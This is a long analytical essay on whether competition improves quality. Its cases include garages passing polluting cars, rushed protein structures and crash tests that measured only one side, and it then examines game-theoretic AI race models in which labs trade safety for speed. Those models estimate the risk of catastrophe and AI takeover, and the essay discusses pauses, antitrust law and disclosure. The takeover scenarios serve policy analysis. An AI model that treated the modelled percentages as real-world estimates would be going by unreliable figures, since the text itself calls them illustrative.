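Cars in crowded neighbourhoods might be cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. The test reads a fault record from the car's own computer. A mechanic can erase this record, but some of the car's self-checks then stay incomplete until someone drives it for a while. The rules allow two incomplete checks for cars from the model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so cheating is easier with older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25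 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which gives garages more chances to be lenient, but this alone would not explain why rivals had almost no effect on newer cars.

Competition had the strongest effect on new garages. Each rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an established one. Forty per cent of new garages closed within a year, so many had little future business to lose and less reason to protect their reputations.

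A comparison with 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, is less convincing. These garages have no customers to win, and Bennett and colleagues point out that they were not more lenient when they had more neighbours. But each additional neighbour was associated with a pass rate about 0.8 percentage points lower. This is nine times the size of the main effect, so the vehicles in areas with more garages probably differed in some way that the adjustments missed. The researchers also caution that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open.

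They estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, about 2% of the number of failed tests. They equate this with the pollution from a million additional cars, but that assumes the passed cars were among the dirtiest 1% on the road. If the passed cars were closer to the dirtiest 5%, which produce half of all emissions, the figure would be about 400,000. The state revoked or suspended 175 licences in 2010, fewer than 2% of the garages in the data, so a lenient garage had little reason to expect punishment.

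Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it, much as some graphics drivers had detected benchmarks. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating of this kind. The research measured competition by each company's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers.

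Less rivalry would not necessarily have produced cleaner cars, however. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed to limit the size of the tanks holding a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, because larger tanks took up luggage space. With smaller tanks, the cars used less fluid and polluted more. An agreement between rivals can also reduce safety if the people it harms have no part in it.

### Races to publish a protein's structure

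Scientists compete to publish first, not to sell at a lower price. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competition in structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins. Researchers in the field deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with objective scores for how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data.

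In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. A project with potential *P* reaches quality *Q*(*m*) after *m* years. The first team to finish gets a share *F* of the credit for its work, and the second team gets a smaller share *G*. If *π* is the chance of being first and *r* is the discount rate, the scientist expects credit worth

*P*·*Q*(*m*)·e^(−*rm*)·(*π*·*F* + (1 − *π*)·*G*)

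Suppose a rival is certainly working on the same protein and started at some unknown moment up to *d* years earlier or later. Two identical scientists will both stop when

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + (*F* − *G*) / (*d*·(*F* + *G*))

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from working slightly longer, and the right side is the loss from waiting, due to the usual discounting and the risk that the rival publishes first.

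Suppose *Q* is 1 − e^(−*m*), the discount rate is 10% a year and *d* is one year. A scientist without a rival works for 2.4 years and reaches 91% of the possible quality. With a rival, if coming second earns 80% as much credit as coming first, the scientist stops after 1.7 years and reaches 83%. If coming second earns no credit, both scientists stop after about eight months and reach 48%.

The 80% case is close to reality. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. Even a fairly small bonus for being first may therefore make scientists hurry.

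In the model, scientists also choose which projects to enter. Important projects attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein predicted that work on the most important proteins would be the most rushed. They tested this on 20,434 structures, using facts known before the work began to predict how often other scientists would cite each one. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were over 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the higher-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

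Important proteins may be harder to work on, which would also lower quality. Controlling for structure size reduced the effect by only about a tenth. A stronger check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to cover many kinds of protein. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more important, but by much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. The remaining 0.3 may come from the difficulty of the proteins, or from some rivalry among the structural-genomics groups.

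These groups are an imperfect comparison, since they work on simpler proteins and deposit their results about a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely wait to write a paper first. Their work was at least as good as other scientists', so fast work is not always careless. They spent slightly longer on more important proteins than on others, while scientists competing for publication spent less time on them.

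Proteins that were in a race had almost the same quality as others once the researchers controlled for size. Hill and Stein argue that scientists hurry because a rival might exist, while the data show only the races that happened. When they instead compare human proteins, which attract more competition, with other proteins, they estimate that competition has a large effect on quality. That estimate is right only if human proteins have no other feature that lowers quality, which is difficult to prove.

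Their survey experiment avoids this problem. They asked some structural biologists to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that there was almost certainly no rival. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned fewer quality checks, but the difference on the overall index was only 3.4%. Hill and Stein found similar effects in most of the other fields they surveyed. Only about one in ten of the structural biologists replied, and what people say about an imaginary project may differ from what they do.

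Other scientists eventually closed about 75% of the quality gap with improved structures, but the best version took an average of 4.1 years to appear, and improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The higher figures count every repeated structure, including many that were no better than the original, so they probably overstate the cost of racing.

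Scientists who had grown usable crystals of a protein used to announce it, and others usually left them to finish the work. Teams therefore competed mostly in the uncertain early stage, when a second team improves the chance of success, and not in the later stage, when haste reduces quality. The custom collapsed as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

### The side of the car that the test hit

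Competition for crash ratings worked well, except on what the ratings left out. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American organisation, began testing crashes in which only the driver's-side front corner of a car hits an obstacle. Most models did badly at first. Manufacturers then strengthened the passenger compartment, and many lengthened the side airbags. Two-thirds of 2017 models earned a "good" rating, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*.

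Cars improved in the laboratory, and IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that drivers were safer in actual crashes too. This is a better result than most computer benchmarks produced, probably because the crash test closely resembles a common type of fatal accident.

But the front passenger did not always get the same protection. In 2016, IIHS ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Concerned Vehicles with Good Driver-Side Crash Protection May Leave Passengers at* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson did as well for the passenger. More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap*.

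Seven vehicles are a small sample, but an older IIHS test supports the explanation that manufacturers were designing for the rating. That test, of a wider frontal crash, also hits only the driver's side, but two of the seven vehicles, the Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4, protected passengers well in that kind of crash. Countries that drive on the left run a similar test with the driver on the other side, so manufacturers selling the same model worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides.

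Manufacturers improved the driver's side, which the test measured, and left the passenger side roughly as it was. There is no sign that they weakened the passenger side to strengthen the driver's side, whereas the English hospitals of the 1990s seem to have let unmeasured quality get worse. IIHS also had a simple remedy, and added a passenger-side rating in 2017.

### What separates the good results from the bad

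The table sorts the cases by who could observe the quality in question, what buyers wanted and whether competition could lower the price. For the protein structures, the "buyers" are the journals and other scientists who give credit.

| Case | Who observed the quality | What buyers wanted | Could the price fall? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 GHz Pentium III | Reviewers, within weeks | A fast chip that worked | Yes | Recall after four weeks |
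| Meltdown and Spectre | Nobody for about 20 years | Speed, and security if they had known of the risk | Yes | Flaws remained |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Purchasers saw waiting times, not deaths | Short waits and low prices | Yes | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients and doctors, in part | Good care | No | Fewer deaths |
| Emissions tests | State inspectors, occasionally | A pass | No | More false passes |
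| Protein structures | Specialists | An important result, first | No price | Lower quality on important proteins |
| Crash protection | IIHS, at first only on the driver's side | Safe cars with good ratings | Yes | Large gains on the tested side |

When prices are fixed, rivals compete on whatever else attracts customers, which was better care in hospitals and dishonest tests in garages. Quality can also improve without fixed prices, since carmakers improved crash protection while competing on price.

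Being able to observe quality matters a great deal, but it does not guarantee that competition will improve quality. Specialists could judge a protein structure, yet researchers still got extra credit for being first. Quality improved most reliably where somebody could measure it and customers rewarded the firm that provided it.

Researchers chose many of these cases because they suspected a problem, so the table can't show how often competition reduces quality. AI seems to resemble the hospitals of the 1990s, because the price of using a model can fall and buyers see its speed and scores much more easily than its safety margin. Some customers also resemble the drivers in New York, because they would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, even if some refusals protect other people.

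## AI race models from 2013: the number of labs and the size of the prize

AI race models extend the patent race models of 1979 by assuming that going faster makes a disaster more likely and that a disaster at one lab also ruins its rivals. The second assumption makes AI labs different from garages that test emissions, because a garage that passes cars that pollute too much does not put its competitors out of business.

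### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

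For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a less able team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but between companies it could just as well be the prize, meaning how much more a firm gets from winning than from losing.

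Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all teams choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*·(1 − *e*), so the team gains the difference, *s*·*e*, that much more often. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

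*ε*·*s*·*e*/*µ* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*e*·*n*)

If *µ*/(*e*·*n*) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e*·*n*), which gives these values.

| Range of capability *µ* | Enmity *e* | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

An extra team reduces what each team loses by cutting safety. A team with four rivals probably wouldn't have won anyway, so it has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. The gain from cutting safety stays the same, since *ε*/*µ* doesn't depend on the number of teams, *n*.

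Risk falls as *µ* rises because skill then matters more to who wins, and cutting safety matters less. With two teams and *µ* = 1, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. With *µ* = 10, the same cut raises it to only 51%, and hardly any team would accept a risk of disaster ten percentage points higher for that gain. Luck weakens effort in Lazear and Rosen's tournaments for the same reason, since extra effort then adds less to the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change *µ* much, because it depends on the technology, but they suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks gains little.

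Enmity between teams may be easier to change. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects. Merging also lowers the number of teams, *n*, and the paper calls it the most helpful way to change that number. Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that skimps on safety is then less likely to beat all the others.

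The model is simple. Each team makes one choice, teams can't spend money to go faster, and each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. The model helps explain why risk might rise or fall, but its percentages aren't estimates of real-world risk.

### A prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. In the model, the industry's total resources are fixed. When they are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

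They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms expect to lose from AGI rather than gain from it, but race anyway.

An invented example follows the same pattern. The winner earns $100 billion if its AGI is safe, but every firm loses $100 billion if there is doom. The chance of doom equals *a*, the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. The discount rate is 10% a year, and AGI would take 2.5 years on average if the whole pool went to speed.

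A firm that reaches AGI expects 100·(1 − *a*) − 100·*a*, or 100 − 200·*a*, in billions. Moving more resources to speed brings that payoff closer, but the added danger costs another 200·*a*, and a firm that wins also gives up its place in the race. If that place is worth *U*, the best share satisfies

100 − 400·*a* = *U*

A firm hurries more when its place in the race is worth less, as in Lee and Wilde's patent race. The table gives the equilibrium for three numbers of firms, first with the original pool and then with ten times the resources per firm.

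| Firms | Chance of doom | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives | Chance of doom with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | $15 billion | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 8 | 27% | −$18 billion | 30% |

With eight firms, each has an equal chance of winning $100 billion if there is no doom. That chance is worth about $9 billion. Each firm also has a 27% chance of losing $100 billion, but one that quits still faces the danger from the other seven and can no longer win. Quitting would delay AGI slightly, but not by enough to make up for losing the chance of the prize. As Dziuda said in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

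This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slowed every firm would relieve the pressure on each one to keep up. There are other possible explanations, though. For example, a leader may think the warnings apply mainly to competitors.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With two firms, AGI is good for them on average, so having it sooner makes a place in the race more valuable. Each firm then has less to gain by winning the prize and puts a larger share of its resources into safety. With eight firms, AGI is bad for them on average, so having it sooner makes a place in the race worth even less, and they put a larger share into speed. At the critical number of firms, which is three in the example, extra resources don't change the risk.

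Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded market and more dangerous in a concentrated one, although it would delay AGI in both. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with different mathematics. It describes a "suicide region", in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. If a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it races, a larger catastrophe gives the firm no extra reason to stop, so the risk does not deter racing in the way that the threat of nuclear war is supposed to deter attacks.

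The paper's remedy is private liability. Liability for ending the world wouldn't deter labs, because no court would be left to enforce it. But the same fault could instead cause a smaller accident, and a lab can't tell in advance which will happen. Making labs pay for smaller accidents therefore discourages them from risking either kind.

### A careful firm and a careful government

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes improve the race by credibly committing to safety. A rival then has less to fear from losing, so it slows down too, and both firms may end up better off.

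In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending 21% on speed instead of 23%, the other trims its own share by about a third of a percentage point. The value of a place in the race rises from $7.3 billion for each firm to $7.4 billion for the careful firm and $8.5 billion for its rival. A commitment to 15% would raise the rival's value to $11.6 billion but reduce the careful firm's to $6.4 billion. A firm acting in its own interest would therefore make only a small commitment, and most of the benefit of a larger one would be lost.

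The model can also include a government project that puts safety first, which could lower the chance of doom by winning the race and by making private firms more cautious. In the eight-firm example, suppose the project has as many resources as all the firms together and devotes 5% of them to speed. It would reach AGI first about 15% of the time, and the overall chance of doom would fall from 27% to 24%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the races the project wins, because the private firms hardly slow down. If there were only two private firms, they would speed up slightly, because they would have another competitor for a prize worth having. The benefit also depends on the government staying cautious when it is losing.

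### The value of one month

Gan asks how much safety a lab would demand in return for arriving a month later. The model's race runs through a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs uses a constant share of its computing power for research on stronger models, 5% for safety, and the rest for serving customers. A slower lab learns more about safety before it builds its most dangerous models, but it also spends longer with each model along the way.

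A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each of the *N* labs is worth *B*, and the one that wins commercial leadership also gets a prize *Π*. The prize's share of the industry's total value is *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *N*·*B*). A head start helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. With Gan's *κ* of 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three were level.

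The cumulative hazard *H* is the hazard rate added up over the takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). *V*, which Gan calls the value of a month, is the amount by which *H* falls if every lab arrives one month later.

Suppose the labs are level and one of them considers waiting a month on its own. It causes only 1/*N* of the hazard, so waiting lowers *H* by *V*/*N*. This raises the expected value of its business by the same proportion, because the business is more likely to survive.

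Waiting has two costs. The lab loses a month's interest, *r*. It is also less likely to win the prize: its chance was 1/*N* and falls by *κ*·(1/*N*)·(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying that by *Π* and dividing by the lab's expected value, (*Π* + *N*·*B*)/*N*, gives a proportional loss of *κ*·(*N* − 1)·*π*/*N*. The lab accepts the delay only if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*·(*N* − 1)·*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

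*V* ≥ *N*·*r* + *κ*·(*N* − 1)·*π*

If a common rule delays all the labs together, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the labs as a group take the whole reduction in hazard into account. They accept the delay if *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25% a month and *π* = 0.5. A racing lab's threshold is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Labs under a common rule would therefore accept a month's delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.05, or 5%, but a racing lab would reject it.

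The next table shows the resulting speed and risk. In the fourth row, a head start affects the odds of winning half as much as before, and in the fifth it does not affect them.

| Case | Research share of computing power | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
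| Three labs, prize half as sensitive to speed | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Making the prize depend less on speed reduces the risk about as much as removing one of the three labs. The threshold is 5.0% with two labs and 10.6% with four. With four labs, everything except the fixed 5% for safety goes to research, so adding a fifth lab makes no further difference.

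At a research share of 0.06%, labs have almost stopped research. They still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so it grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. If investors stopped paying for new chips when research slowed, labs under the common rule would take far longer to finish than the table shows.

### What the percentages rest on

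The 75% for three racing labs is an assumption that Gan takes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American labs. That article gives an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and three companies "for the sake of example", and describes the speed and the difficulty as highly uncertain. It also suggests that strict risk limits could reduce the 75% to around 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, and uses this to work out how much a month of safety research helps.

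Gan also assumes the racing speed, with three labs putting half of their computing power into research, rather than deriving it from the model. Gan finds that a month of delay is worth 8.3% at that speed, then chooses *κ* so that labs refuse it. The threshold's size therefore follows from the assumed speed. The exercise does show that interest and shared hazard, which together make up only 0.75%, could not produce such a fast race if delay really were that valuable.

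Delay may be less valuable. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, Gan's threshold falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* fits, because interest and shared hazard alone would push labs beyond the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. These estimates aren't directly comparable because they are not about a full-speed takeoff, but they fall in the range where the contest for the prize isn't needed to explain the race.

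The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If the prize first stops depending on speed, risk falls from 75% to 12%. If each lab then also has to count all the hazard from its own research, risk falls to 6%. In this order, the contest accounts for 63 points of the 69-point drop, or 91%. If each lab has to count all the hazard first, risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The effects of the two causes multiply, so no single percentage is correct. Gan's average over both orders is 65%, or 44% in the version that starts from a 25% risk.

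The effect of adding labs also depends on whether each one is assumed to add hazard. In the main version, total hazard stays the same however many labs there are, provided they keep the same research share, so each new lab reduces the amount that each of the others contributes. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, which Gan also considers, the threshold is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, an extra lab can make each one slow down. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

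The labs in this model earn nothing from customers during the race, and they cannot choose how much to spend on safety. Gan tests the second restriction by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall further if the labs did not also raise the share of their computing power that goes into research from 50% to 75%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, not to slow the race.

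### One lab slows down, or every lab publishes

Gan's model gives less reason for optimism about a firm that acts alone than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model does. If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Most of that reduction comes from the careful lab's own models. If the other two had kept going at full speed, the risk would have been about 61%. Instead, they slow down a little because each now has only one serious competitor. The careful lab arrives four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. More moderate restraint does not work much better. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, whereas a rule holding all three labs to 10% would lower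 it to 52%.

Rivals might even speed up when one lab becomes more careful. In Gan's model, a small step toward caution by one lab slows the others only if the prize is more than *N*·(*N* − 2) times what a losing lab keeps, where *N* is the number of labs. With three labs, the threshold is three times, and Gan's main case lies exactly on this boundary. The two papers therefore disagree about how rivals respond to a careful firm, and neither includes direct evidence from AI labs.

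A promise by all the labs to slow down would also fail unless somebody enforced it. At the common rule's pace, waiting another month is worth 0.25%, but a racing lab would wait only if it were worth at least 8.3%, so each lab would gain by going back to its old speed.

Requiring publication changes these incentives without setting a speed. If every lab had to immediately publish all its findings about making models more capable, they would all work from the same knowledge, and none could get ahead by doing more research. Each lab's research would also bring forward every lab's next model, with all the danger that involves, so it could no longer leave most of the hazard to others. Gan shows that both causes of the race disappear and that the labs' combined research falls to the pace of the common rule.

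This is an extreme case. Publishing six months late gives a lab a six-month head start, which multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Labs could keep their best research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. Open-weight developers already release their models, but a model's parameters don't fully reveal how its developer trained it. Labs that publish nothing can also use what they learn from these models.

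AI Futures Project proposes a more limited use of publication. Labs would spend perhaps 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results from it. An auditor would then have less need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a lab that used this computing power to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors.

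### Adding a lab, or merging two

All three models link more labs to more risk, but they don't add a lab in the same way.

| Model | Held fixed when a lab joins | How the other labs respond | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown | The range of possible capability | Less safety, because each is less likely to win | Rises, unless all the teams still choose complete safety |
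| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | A larger share goes to speed | Rises |
| Gan, main version | Each lab's computing power, and total hazard at a given research share | More research | Rises until research reaches its limit |
| Gan, separate hazards | Each lab's computing power and each lab's hazard | More research up to three labs, then possibly less | Rises in the cases calculated |

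A new lab's entry can fit any of these assumptions. If the lab hires researchers from the leaders and buys chips that they would have bought, the fixed pool fits well. If it brings in new investors, the industry's resources grow, as in Gan's model. If its AI systems can cause a disaster that the other labs' systems would not have caused, each lab's hazard should be counted separately. The agreement between the race models is still informative because their conclusion doesn't depend on any one of these assumptions.

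A merger reduces the number of labs, so the models suggest that letting two labs merge could make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fits this question best, since the merged firm keeps both firms' resources. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, but this removes one lab's chips from the race instead of giving them to a merged lab. Adding those chips back would not change the speed in the model, because labs there have no use for chips outside the race and would devote a smaller share of a larger stock to research. A real lab with more chips than it needed for its customers might well go faster.

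None of these models includes prices, the usefulness of products or customers who can leave, so they cannot show whether a safer race is worth the higher prices that a merger might bring. A merger could also weaken the pressure to maintain quality, since a lab without close rivals keeps more of its customers after a scandal. The risk could fall without a merger if investors or customers responded less to small differences in release dates. Long contracts or easy switching between models would reduce the value of being first by a few weeks.

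### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement on speed would leave customers with as many labs to choose from as before, though it may be illegal in the United States. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and limits on output are the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could well see a joint pause as one of these, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

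A lab that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it makes no agreement. If Congress required every lab to pause, most of the legal problem would disappear, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead also discusses an arrangement in which each lab signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which tests models and orders pauses. This would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more effective, but they also make it harder to defend because they are evidence of an agreement.

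Appealing to safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because courts applying antitrust law assume that competition is good for buyers and won't consider whether an industry would be better off without it. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, where much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

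Gan suggests treating rules about research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices or output. The model gives some support for this distinction. Under the common rule, labs shift half of their computing power from research to serving customers, raising the share that serves customers from 45% to about 95%. Customers would get more of the present models but wait longer for better ones. The model doesn't include prices, so it is unclear whether customers would be better or worse off. Subscribers may object to slower development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a case which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development.

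Existing legal routes are not very practical. Gan points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies. The law and policy journal Just Security objects that the act's notification process will generally not be available for AI safety work, which moves too fast for formal contracts. Official advice on a particular plan often takes months. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and only began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to the think tank American Action Forum.

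AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The German carmakers' agreement on small exhaust-fluid tanks is a good reason to be suspicious.

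The race models suggest that labs could want a common rule for entirely selfish reasons and still be right that it would make people safer. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' combined profits and also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. What an agreement covers and who can check it matter more than the labs' motives. An agreement that let the labs discuss prices or divide up customers would add the usual harms of a cartel without making any model safer.

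A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a narrower exemption, letting companies share information and make agreements solely to reduce certain security risks, such as backdoors and manipulated data. That wording suits defence against attackers better than a limit on the speed of research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

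An exemption would let labs make an agreement, but in Gan's model each lab would still gain by secretly breaking it, so they would also need inspections and penalties. A law that set the same limit for every lab would need inspections too, but it would bind labs that refused to sign an agreement.

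## AI race models from 2013: what rivals can see and when they release

Labs see little of each other beyond scores and release dates. A lab could cut its safety testing, or stop training stronger models, for months before its rivals noticed. Inspectors could help rivals see both. The effect on a race would depend on what the inspectors reveal, because some information about rivals makes labs more careful and some makes them hurry.

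### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger usually grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the version of their model described earlier, no team knows any capability, even its own. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 2 and the highest level of enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster in that version is zero. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

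When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so it expects at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*·(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to fight as long as

*s*·(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

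Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, its best safety level in the example is half that, 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. Suppose both teams then learn each other's capability. If team B has 0.5, A can choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. If B has 1.4, A's safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is higher when they know each other's capability.

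Letting labs see each other's capabilities doesn't raise the risk at every level of enmity. If capabilities run from 0 to 1 and enmity is only 0.5, the risk is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when each lab knows only its own. The risk is always lowest when labs don't know any capabilities, including their own, but a lab can hardly avoid learning from its own tests.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A team whose score is *d* higher than its rival's, after subtracting safety, wins with probability

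*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*·*d*))

The parameter *m* is called decisiveness. When *m* is very large, even the smallest lead decides the race, as in the older model. With *e* = 1, setting the derivative of a team's expected payoff to zero gives *s* = 1/(*m*·(1 − *P*)), up to a maximum of 1. Evenly matched teams each have *P* = 1/2, so both choose *s* = 2/*m*, subject to the same maximum. The table applies this formula to two teams that know each other's capability.

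| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, level teams | Disaster risk, capabilities one unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 18% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |

Luck makes evenly matched teams much safer because they gain less by cutting safety. It makes unequal teams somewhat more dangerous because a weak team that has cut safety might still win.

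Teams that can't see each other respond less to luck. They never find out that one of them is far ahead, so a weak team keeps taking risks. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6, which means a team with a lead of 0.1 wins at least 65% of the time.

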